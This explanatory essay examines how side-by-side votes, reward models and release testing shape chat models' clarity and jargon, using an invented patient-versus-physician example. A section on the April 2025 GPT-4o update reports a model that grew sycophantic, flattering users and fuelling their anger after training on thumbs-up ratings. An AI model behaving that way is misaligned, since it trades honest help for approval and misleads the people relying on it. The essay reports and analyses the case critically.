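Adding a measure of jargon to the formula would be technically easy. Li and colleagues point out that another model can extract features from the responses, as Gemini later did for tone. A model could count the unexplained specialist terms in each response, and the computer would fit a weight for that count.

However, the count would depend on the reader, and Arena doesn't record what its voters know. A single weight would also average over audiences. In the invented example, an even pool of patients and physicians would produce a small weight against jargon, which is far too weak for patients and has the wrong sign for physicians. A separate weight for each audience would solve this, but it would require the same information about voters as separate scores do.

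The weight could also be wrong for everyone. Jargon usually counted against a response in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, but it slightly helped in ordinary preference data, probably because it tends to come with more detail there. Style control fitted to ordinary votes might therefore give jargon a positive weight. It would then deduct points from models that use specialist terms, even though voters had liked the detail. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with length, since explaining each step of an answer can make it both longer and better. They hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

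Controlling for jargon could mislead a developer even if jargon were measured perfectly. Suppose two models give patients the same facts, but one usually writes like Response B and the other like Response A. Patients prefer the plain model 80% of the time, which gives it a 241-point lead. Style control would attribute that whole lead to jargon and score the two models as equal. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would conclude that either would do.

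The controlled score estimates how the models would compare if they used the same amount of jargon. This is useful to a developer who plans to rewrite the responses in a house style and mainly wants the model with the best content. The hospital will show patients the responses unedited, so it needs the uncontrolled score, calculated from patients' votes.

Controlling for length already causes some of this problem. Response B is longer than Response A partly because it explains what bradykinin is. A leaderboard that controls for length removes some of the credit for that explanation, as if it were padding.

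Caoui does the opposite and counts style as part of what users get from a model. Caoui estimates that, for users who wanted practical guidance, improvements in tone, readability and formatting accounted for 44–47% of the gains from better models between July 2024 and July 2025. For coding, the share was about 29%. These figures come from votes, so they measure what voters liked, which may differ from what they understood.

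### Reading level in Arena votes

Readability formulas are a rough substitute for a measure of jargon, and two analyses have tested whether they help predict Arena votes.

Liu (2026) used about 98,000 suitable conversations from the 140,000 that LMArena released in 2025. For each vote, Liu calculated how the two responses differed on 11 features, including word count, Flesch–Kincaid grade, formatting, flattery and hedging, then predicted the winner from these differences alone. The predictions ranked a random win above a random loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor, followed by bold type and paragraph structure, while flattery made no detectable difference.

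Better models may simply write longer responses, so Liu also looked at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The figure for style fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions from the models' overall win rates. Word count mattered much less for these pairs, and formatting mattered more.

Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant" is too strong. The 58.5% figure is not far above chance, and two models with similar overall win rates can give responses of very different quality to a particular prompt. If the better response also has clearer paragraphs, some of the effect of its content will be attributed to its formatting.

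Voters may care a great deal about difficult language even though reading grade wasn't among Liu's strongest predictors. Liu fitted one weight for all prompts, so opposite preferences on different topics could average out to nearly zero. Caoui's results suggest that preferences do differ in this way. Caoui let the weights vary with the content of the prompt and used two other readability measures, Flesch reading ease and the SMOG index, which is based on the number of words with three or more syllables. Voters favoured more complex language in maths and coding, and disliked it in most requests for practical guidance.

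Caoui's result is the closest parallel in the Arena data to the split between patients and physicians, though Caoui divided the votes by topic rather than by reader. People who ask about coding probably know more coding terms than people who ask about their health know medical terms.

### Do the rankings still track accuracy?

If voters reward length and formatting, a leaderboard may not show which models are right. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested this on five benchmarks with known answers, covering maths, science, reasoning and general knowledge. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so models had to write out their responses. An AI grader, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, then compared pairs of responses without seeing the correct answer and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. The researchers fitted Bradley–Terry scores to these verdicts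 and compared the resulting ranking of 10 to 27 models with their ranking by accuracy.

On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently. On the fifth, SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which the grader itself answered only 4.9% correctly, the rankings disagreed on 20% of pairs. That was still much better than the 38% when the same grader marked each response right or wrong separately. Comparing responses no longer had an advantage when the grader was o3, which answered more of the questions correctly.

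Controlling for length, formatting and the grader's preference for models from its own developer barely changed the rankings. This is surprising because in about 58% of comparisons both responses were right or both were wrong, so the grader had to choose on some basis other than correctness. Even when Remeli and Hardt used only those comparisons, the ranking put about 16% of model pairs in a different order than accuracy did, compared with about 10% when they used all comparisons.

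A response's appearance can indicate how accurate the model is, because less accurate models more often failed to stop after their final answer and repeated themselves. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to responses on one benchmark, which cut the first response's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one response was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

This is good evidence that biased verdicts on individual pairs can still add up to an accurate ranking when questions have correct answers, the grader is looking for correctness, and the models differ noticeably. Remeli and Hardt excluded models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, but restoring them for the maths benchmark had only a limited effect. They didn't test models trained specifically to win comparisons. Such training could make answers that look right less likely to be right.

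The study can't show whether votes identify the clearest model, or whether patients and physicians would produce the same ranking. Both responses to the cough question are correct, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them, and an AI grader can judge correctness without considering what the patient knows. The scores are also relative, so most patients could still be unable to follow the top model's responses.

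A researcher could run a similar test for clarity by measuring comprehension instead of accuracy. Patients would read responses from a dozen models and answer questions about what they had read, and the researcher would rank the models by the share of correct answers. Other patients would compare the same responses in pairs, and their votes would produce a second ranking. If the two rankings matched, developers could use votes as an inexpensive substitute for tests of understanding, at least for that audience.

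## How comparisons train the next model

Developers use side-by-side verdicts to train chat models as well as to score them on leaderboards. Training can turn a slight preference among graders into a pattern that appears in nearly every response the next model writes.

### From verdicts to a trained model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps:

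1. Graders compare pairs of responses.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, so that winners tend to score higher than losers.
3. The developer trains the chat model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

In the second step, a computer adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

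loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the reward model gives the plain Response B a score of 1.2 and the technical Response A 0.4. It then predicts that B will win 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the grader picked B and 1.17 if the grader picked A.

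In the even mix of patients and physicians from the previous section, B won 55% of the votes. The loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by 0.20, the natural logarithm of 0.55 ÷ 0.45.

In the third step, β is the weight of the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows that without the penalty, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring response every time, however small its lead.

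Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model, making winning responses more probable relative to losing ones. In theory it leads to the same behaviour as RLHF with the same β, so the calculations below apply to both.

### How a slight majority becomes a strong habit

Suppose the chat model can answer the cough question only with A or B, and training continues until it reaches the best strategy. Then:

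new odds of B = old odds of B × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

This is the formula from the length-penalty experiment, with the reward gap in place of the saving in tokens. If the model originally wrote B half the time, its odds of writing B were 1 to 1. With a reward gap of 0.20 and a β of 0.1, the new odds are exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so the model writes B about 88% of the time.

The table shows how often a model that started at 50% would write B with other majorities and penalties.

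| Votes for B | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, a 51% majority for B is enough to make the model write B almost every time.

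The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model wrote B. With 55% of votes for B and a β of 0.1, training would raise B's share of responses from 1% to only 7%, or from 99% to 99.9%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the general result that training shifts a behaviour little if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it.

Amplification can be useful. If the 45% who voted for A had clicked the wrong button, B would be better for everyone, and the model should write it every time. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a well-known preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, probably often by mistake. In the cough example, though, the minority is mainly physicians who want a different answer.

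The loss also treats a weak preference the same as a strong one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart. They chose the same side in 17 of the 29 cases where they had first called a response "slightly" better (59%), and in 74% of the cases where they had called it "much" better. The difference could be chance with so few comparisons, but 59% is not far above guessing. Random votes would cancel out, but training would amplify a small bias that many graders share.

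Real training differs from this calculation because reward models make errors, developers may stop early, and a chat model chooses among far more than two responses. Even so, real models have strong habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The responses formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Amplification could explain this, but so could similar training data, and the researchers didn't test the cause.

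### A slight preference for overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for a small shared bias of this kind. They had Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue about 10,000 medical abstracts, using both the base version and a version with further training that included DPO. The version with further training used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.

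They then imitated the feedback procedure. From thousands of abstracts written by the later version, they chose 30 pairs. The abstracts in each pair were on the same topic and of similar length, but one used many of these words and the other used few. They left out abstracts containing the most notorious of the words, such as "delve", in case participants recognised them. They recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire graders in the Global South, and asked which abstract each person preferred overall.

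Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants preferred the abstracts with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. By the formula above, a preference of that size would move a model from 50% to 72% with a β of 0.1, and to over 99.9% with a β of 0.01.

However, the preference may not be real. The main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, also puts the preference at 52.4%. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test compares it with 0% instead of 50%. Their figures imply a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the result is consistent with no preference.

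The results also varied by word. Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, won only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants noticed the word and disliked it. If so, graders today might vote against words that earlier graders helped to spread.

The experiment is still a useful illustration of how a chat model could pick up a habit nobody asked for, since a grader who sees "underscore" once has little reason to object.

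### When the prompt reveals the reader

Developers can reduce amplification by preserving some variety in the model's responses. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so a developer can keep responses varied without changing how closely they follow the original model. At one setting, a model that started out writing B 50% of the time would write it 55% of the time, matching the votes. They found that intermediate settings worked best in practice, because quality fell when responses became too varied.

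Varying the answer in proportion to the votes doesn't help the patient, who would still get the technical answer 45% of the time. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a 51–49 split. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time, while varying the answer disappoints every user about half the time.

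A model can give more readers the version they prefer if it chooses after learning who is asking. In the cough example, patients prefer B 80% of the time and physicians prefer A 70% of the time. With equal numbers of each, a model that wrote each version as often as voters chose it would give readers the version they prefer about 50% of the time. Always writing B would raise this to 55%, and choosing by audience would raise it to 75%.

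A reward model can learn to score responses differently for different readers if prompts reveal who the reader is. Suppose half the prompts begin "I'm a GP" and the other half "I've just started this pill". The reward gap in favour of B is then 1.39 for the patients' prompts and −0.85 for the physicians'. With a β of 0.1, the trained model writes B for more than 99.9% of the patients and about 0.02% of the physicians. Amplification now gives most readers the response they prefer, but the 20% of patients who wanted A would almost never get it.

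This works only if the graders' preferences change with the prompt. If the same crowd workers judge responses to both kinds of prompt, the reward model learns what crowd workers think a GP wants. Many prompts, including the original cough question, also don't show who the reader is, so the reward model has to use an average preference.

### What the reward averages when the reader is unknown

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what kind of average this is. They introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the grader's profession, mood or instructions.

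They proved that, with unlimited verdicts on all pairs of responses, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. Suppose the earlier one-line reply, "Some blood-pressure pills can make you cough", is added to the cough pair as Response C, and that 60% of graders are physicians who rank the responses A, B, C, while 40% are patients who rank them B, C, A.

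| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If graders compared only A and B, the reward model would score A higher. Once they also compare both with C, it scores B higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reward therefore depends on which other responses the developer happened to collect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that near-copies of a response can also distort the reward, and proposes giving less weight to responses that resemble others in the data.

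The Borda count also ignores how much each reader gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for American college applicants, most of whom are from high-income families and find it slightly annoying to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. For a few users, though, the information determines whether they can afford college. The majority's preference wins the comparisons, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants.

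The same could happen with the cough pair. If physicians find B only slightly tedious and patients can't use A at all, B does more good overall, but A still wins 60% of direct comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. A developer would need other information, such as ratings of how useful each response was or a test of what readers understood.

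These proofs treat each response separately and assume far more data than any developer has, so a real reward model won't follow the Borda count exactly. But the researchers also found effects of hidden context in real data. Graders of one public dataset had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves, with nothing to show which criterion applied to each pair, scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 4%. Mixing answers to "which is better?" and "which is clearer?" could cause similar errors in a reward model.

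### Do reward models track people who disagree?

Infinity-Chat, by Jiang and colleagues, is a dataset of open-ended questions that people had asked chatbots. For 500 pairs of responses to 50 of these questions, it includes the preferences of 25 people per pair. Most preference datasets have only a few verdicts per pair, too few to tell whether people are split 60–40 or evenly.

The researchers then compared the average human preference with scores from six leading reward models. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.40. GPT-4o, grading overall quality, reached 0.24. The probability that ordinary language models assigned to each response is a simpler measure, but it did better than most of the reward models, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.46.

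The best reward model's correlation fell to 0.21 and GPT-4o's to 0.18 on the 60% of pairs that people considered most similar in quality. Correlations also fell on the pairs people disagreed about most. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models and AI graders are poorly calibrated when people disagree.

Some of this drop would occur even with a good reward model. When people are evenly divided on every pair, the averages are all close to zero, and the small differences that remain are partly chance. For training, it matters more whether the reward model gives such pairs nearly equal scores, which a correlation doesn't measure. If 13 people prefer B and 12 prefer A, the gap between their scores should be 0.08, and with a β of 0.1 the trained model would write B 69% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly gives a gap of 1, the trained model will write B more than 99.9% of the time.

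A newer dataset shows a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each response. An AI grader making two-way judgements scored 0.93 when all five agreed, 0.80 when only a majority did, and about 0.76 when the most common label had no majority. All five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses, so a developer who tests an AI grader on clear cases will overestimate how well it does on the rest.

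### Rewards that represent disagreement

A reward model can give each response a range of scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this for the mixed dataset and for each half separately. The ranges were wider for the mixed dataset, which showed that information was missing. Differences between the responses explained 53% of the variation in scores for the mixed dataset, compared with 89% and 77% for the two halves. They then judged each response by the low end of its range. In their best version, this cut the preference for harmful responses from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

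For the cough question, the same caution might favour an answer that neither group strongly dislikes, such as one that names and explains the ARB. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops this approach using datasets with several verdicts per pair, so the model can learn from the size of the majority. A wide range still doesn't show which readers prefer which response.

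Other methods try to identify the reader. *MiCRo* (2025) learns several reward models for different subgroups and uses the prompt to weight them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's preferences from a few example choices.

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind first learn a set of features from many people's verdicts, then estimate how much a new person cares about each feature. Their theory suggests that, for a fixed budget, a developer should collect a few verdicts from each of many people. With a small group of graders, some error remains no matter how many pairs they judge. The developer must also record which verdicts came from the same person.

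They tested the method on 500 simulated users, who each liked or disliked 13 features of a response, such as its length. After seeing ten of a user's choices, the reward model predicted the rest correctly about 70% of the time, and it adapted well with 30. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices, did no better than chance. But the simulated users never changed their minds, while the people who judged pairs twice for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the same side only 68% of the time. Real patients would therefore probably need to make more than 30 choices.

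Most patients won't judge even 30 pairs, so a developer might use their past conversations instead. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 pairs in which one response met a particular user's criteria and the other was written to avoid them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly at most 76% of the time, depending on the topic. The models had no information about the user, which makes this result less damning. The responses that met the criteria were also rated somewhat more helpful in general, which gave the models another clue.

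Adding the user's past questions made the reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. So for the cough question, a reward model may judge responses more accurately with a note that the reader "doesn't know drug names" than with a year of the reader's chats about blood pressure.

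Predicting people's ratings remains difficult. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), the scores of trained reward models correlated at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, similar to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as graders. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper notes that a personalised response would ideally be judged by the user it was written for.

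Even that user's preference can change with the situation. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with help from an AI assistant. Four novices later compared some of the responses without time pressure and preferred those adapted to their level, which gave more context and explanation. The paper suggests that novices in a hurry may prefer shorter answers, even if they learn less from them. Four people are too few to establish this, but if it is true, a reward model would need information about how much time the patient has, as well as how much pharmacology the patient knows.

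## How comparisons and complaints decide what is released and repaired

A training run produces a candidate model, which may not be better than the one people already use. The developer compares the two in several ways before deciding whether to release the candidate. After release, users' complaints strongly influence what the developer repairs.

### The release loop

The steps for ChatGPT appear in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and other companies probably work in a broadly similar way:

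1. Staff run the candidate on sets of test questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and safety.
2. Experienced testers talk to it at length and form an impression, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some companies also give customers early access.
3. A small number of users get the candidate while everyone else keeps the current model. In this live test, or A/B test, the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and choices between side-by-side responses.
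4. The company releases the candidate and watches for complaints. Outside comparisons arrive too, such as the results for GPT-5.6 that Prolific published a day after its release.
5. If something is wrong, the company can restore the old model, add a setting, train a new version, or rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each chat).

Suppose the current model answers the cough question with the plain Response B, and the candidate answers it with the technical Response A. The test questions may not reveal the change because both answers are correct, and a tester who knows some pharmacology may not notice it. A patient in the live test would probably notice, but many people never click a rating button. The company would need about 43,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in thumbs-down ratings from 1.0% to 1.2% of responses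 at the usual 5% significance level, and the ratings alone would not show what people disliked.

A developer can learn from a complaint which words to fix, for example when a user asks "What is an airway afferent?" But users choose whether to complain, so the developer can't tell how many others agree.

A company can change a system prompt within hours to try to repair a fault. Retraining takes longer and produces another candidate model, which may have new faults, so the company must repeat the same steps.

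### GPT-4o, April 2025: good ratings and uneasy testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

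Before release, the update generally did well on the test questions, and the small number of users in the live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged it. The company chose to release the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague misgivings.

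Users in the live test could only show whether they liked the responses. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may give a thumbs-up to a response that calls the plan brave, long before finding out whether the advice was good. In its first statement about the update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The live test also measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had introduced a new reward signal based on the same ratings. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up would probably do well on that test whether or not it had become more useful, and including more users wouldn't have fixed this.

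OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The formula for how training amplifies a preference shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the sycophantic answer 5% of the time, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the reward for it. With a β of 0.1, any one change would raise the rate to about 12%, which a small test could easily miss. If the effects add up, all three would raise it to 51%. A developer therefore needs to test the combined model for the same faults as each separate change.

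After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the live test looks good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. One case can't show that impressions are generally more reliable than live tests. When a tester has a vague feeling that something is off, the developer can turn it into a specific question by asking for examples, building pairs of responses that differ only in whatever seemed off, and showing them to more people.

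Unclear writing could get through the same way, since a patient might give a thumbs-up to a vague answer full of jargon without learning why the pill causes a cough.

### GPT-5.1, November 2025: a claim about jargon and one example

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (12 November 2025), describes the responses of GPT-5.1 Thinking, the version for harder questions, as "clearer, with less jargon and fewer undefined terms" than those of GPT-5 Thinking.

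These are two different claims, because a response can keep a technical term and explain it, as Response B does with "bradykinin". A shorter launch post, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, omits the distinction: "Responses are clearer with less jargon".

OpenAI published no count of terms, win rate or comprehension test to support either claim. The only figures it gave for the Thinking model were about speed. The model was roughly twice as fast as its predecessor on the quickest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest. The only evidence about clarity is one pair of responses to a request to explain two baseball statistics, BABIP and wRC+.

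GPT-5.1's newer response is easier to understand in some ways. It writes out "At-Bats" and "Sacrifice Flies" in the formula for BABIP, while GPT-5 uses abbreviations such as "AB" and "SF" with a key underneath. GPT-5 also mentions a third statistic, "WAR", without explaining it. But GPT-5.1 doesn't explain "HBP" (hit by pitch), and it spells out "wOBA" as "weighted on-base average", which doesn't help much if the reader has never heard of on-base average. Its response is also noticeably longer, so a reader who preferred it might have liked the extra detail.

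Both responses end by offering examples from the Toronto Blue Jays, a team the question doesn't mention. The models therefore probably had information about this user, who sounds like a baseball fan. A newcomer to the sport might have found both responses hard to follow. OpenAI also picked the example, so even a perfect pair of responses would be little evidence of how the model usually writes.

GPT-5.1 may still use less jargon than GPT-5, as claimed. OpenAI may have run comparisons that it didn't publish, and it wrote that users had asked for a model that was enjoyable to talk to as well as smart. Panigrahi and August tested how well GPT-5.1 could vary its jargon across five reading levels, not whether it used less than GPT-5, so their results can't confirm or refute the claim.

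With the release, OpenAI also changed how users could set the tone of responses. Users could choose among presets such as Professional, Friendly and Quirky, and some could adjust how concise or warm the model was. The Efficient preset, which OpenAI described as "concise and plain", was the most relevant to jargon. None of the presets specified what the reader already knew, so a physician and a patient who both picked Efficient might want different answers.

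Paid subscribers kept access to GPT-5 for three months so they could compare the two models. People can make such comparisons on their own questions over weeks and then complain about specific responses, although they know which model wrote each response.

### Claude Opus 5, July 2026: praise at launch and complaints in August

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, includes about two dozen statements from early customers, two of them about clarity. One customer, whose product handles open-ended analytical work, found the responses "clearer and more concise". Another wrote that Opus 5 explained its reasoning more clearly than any model the customer had used.

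Anthropic chose which of these testimonials to publish, and readers can't tell what the customers were asked or how many others disagreed. The announcement contains many scores for coding, office work and science but none for writing. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, also lists gains in several technical areas but doesn't mention clearer prose.

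Less than four weeks later, the main complaint in two Reddit communities for Claude users was that they couldn't read what the model wrote, according to the independent newsletter The Daily Claude (2026). In a post with 205 upvotes, a developer with a decade of experience complained that some sentences could barely be parsed and said that Claude Fable, another Anthropic model, didn't have this problem. Another user had tried different settings and written instructions, then put aside several projects to avoid reading the output. Others recommended going back to an older model or asking Opus 5 to explain again in plain terms.

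The vote counts show that the complaint was popular, but they don't measure how common the problem was. The most popular of the three posts, with about 1,100 upvotes, was a screenshot whose top comment parodied the model's style, so people may have voted for the joke. Satisfied users also have little reason to start a thread about how readable a model is.

The early customers and the people who complained could both be right. The customers mostly described how well the model did their companies' work, while the people who complained were reading a coding agent's reports for hours at a time. Invented labels and tiresome habits build up over long sessions, so a short trial before launch would reveal fewer of them.

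For people who supervise coding agents, the problem is more than irritating. The Daily Claude pointed out that a developer who only skims an agent's reports approves its work without reviewing it.

### A setting that shortens responses

Around 20 August, Anthropic added an output style called Concise to Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude. When a user selects it, the model gives the result first, without preamble, but should be as thorough as before. Users can still ask for the full detail.

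The newsletter covered the setting and the complaints in the same issue, so those particular threads probably didn't prompt it. Earlier complaints may have.

The setting addressed only part of the problem. Some users had complained about filler and self-correction, which a shorter response would reduce. Others had complained about sentences they couldn't follow, and shortening those could make them even harder to follow, as the length-penalty experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests. Several Reddit commenters also doubted that an output style would fix the writing. Users had to switch the setting on, so it didn't help people who didn't know it existed.

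Anthropic could have asked people who complained to mark the passages that annoyed them, to find out which problem was more common. If they mostly marked whole paragraphs as unnecessary, a shorter style would be a reasonable fix. If they marked individual phrases as incomprehensible, the model would need to explain more.

### Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026: clearer, according to testers

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, about a month after the complaints. *Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 packs more brains for fewer bucks* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged users' concerns about how Opus 5 communicated. An engineer at the finance company Ramp, who had been frustrated by verbose, hard-to-follow output, wrote that Opus 5.5 "fixes it". An engineer at the Chicago Trading Company called its writing more coherent than Opus 5's.

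On its product page *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic promises that the model puts what matters first, avoids jargon and follows the user's writing rules. Following the user's rules may be the most useful of these for experts, who can ask for the technical terms the model would otherwise avoid. Six days later, Anthropic made a similar claim about a cheaper model in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), again citing early testers' impressions.

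Anthropic supports some of its other claims in more detail. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, its guide for developers, describes tests in which the model read values from dense charts more accurately than Opus 5, even when Opus 5 was given far more computation. On communication, the guide states only that the model reports plainly what it did, what it found and what it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 opens with a list of improvements that covers coding, computer use, reasoning and professional work, but not clearer writing.

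Testimonials are weak evidence because Opus 5 had received similar ones. Suppose a company can find a customer to praise a model's clarity 90% of the time when the model is clearer than its predecessor, and 70% when it isn't. Such praise would then raise the probability that the model is clearer from 50% to only 56%. The Opus 5.5 testimonials are somewhat stronger evidence than this, since the Ramp engineer described the specific fault that users had complained about. But the engineers presumably knew which model they were using, and Opus 5.5 was also faster and better at their work, which could have improved their opinion of its prose.

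Measurements of the text, including Clark and colleagues' counts of unusual wording, also suggest improvement. *AI 写作特征减少* (杨, 2026) reports Arena's finding that ten of 12 measures improved even though responses became slightly longer. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports a marketing agency's finding that word choice moved 19% closer to human writing. Together, the measurements and testimonials make it likely that the prose improved, but they don't show how much better people understood it.

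A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Anthropic could take sessions that led to complaints and have both models write the final report from the same record. Programmers who hadn't seen the session would each read one report, then answer questions about what the agent had changed, what still didn't work and what they needed to decide. If the readers of Opus 5.5's reports answered more questions correctly, that would show the repair worked, at least for that audience.

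### Testing variants on a public leaderboard

A developer can also let the public choose between candidate models before release. Arena lets companies enter unreleased models under code names, and voters judge them like any other model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million Arena battles and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. They argued that testing many variants and publishing only the best result gives a company an unfair advantage.

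Part of the advantage is luck. If a company enters several identical copies of one model, and each receives 1,000 votes against opponents as strong as the model, chance alone gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or 11 Elo points. The more copies the company enters, the further the highest-scoring copy is likely to score above the model's true level.

| Identical copies entered | Expected boost to the best score |
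|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 13 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

A 22-point boost is larger than the 19-point gap between the top two models when Scale AI launched Showdown. The boost would shrink as votes arrived after release, because the copy had gained it by luck.

Real variants also differ from one another, and the part of the advantage that comes from those differences lasts. If some variants write long, cheerful responses and others write short, dry ones, the winner will tend to have the style that Arena's voters like. A company that enters 27 variants and keeps the favourite can therefore fit a model to those voters without training it on their votes.

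A model's rank can depend heavily on which version is entered. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had optimised for conversation reached second place on Arena's leaderboard. The version that Meta released to developers ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the first version was customised, and announced that it was updating its policies.

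Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received about 30% between them. To find out how useful such data could be, the researchers trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

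Arena disputed much of this. It replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, and that a company that submits more models than others isn't treating them unfairly. It said private tests help developers find out which version people prefer. It also objected that an AI grader, not human voters, had produced the win rates on Arena-Hard, and that the researchers had understated the share of open models.

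The objection about the AI grader is fair, since a gain on Arena-Hard might be smaller with human voters. Several of the researchers also worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But Arena's defence of private testing is most convincing for a developer whose users resemble Arena's voters. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients gains little from knowing which of 27 models was the favourite of voters who mostly ask about other things.

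Arena ranks only models that the public can use, so a company can't collect a public score for a model it never releases. The current minimum of 1,000 votes reduces the effect of luck on each score but doesn't limit how many variants a company can try. Readers could interpret a score better if Arena listed how many variants the developer had tested privately.

### The Model Spec, October 2026: less guidance on style

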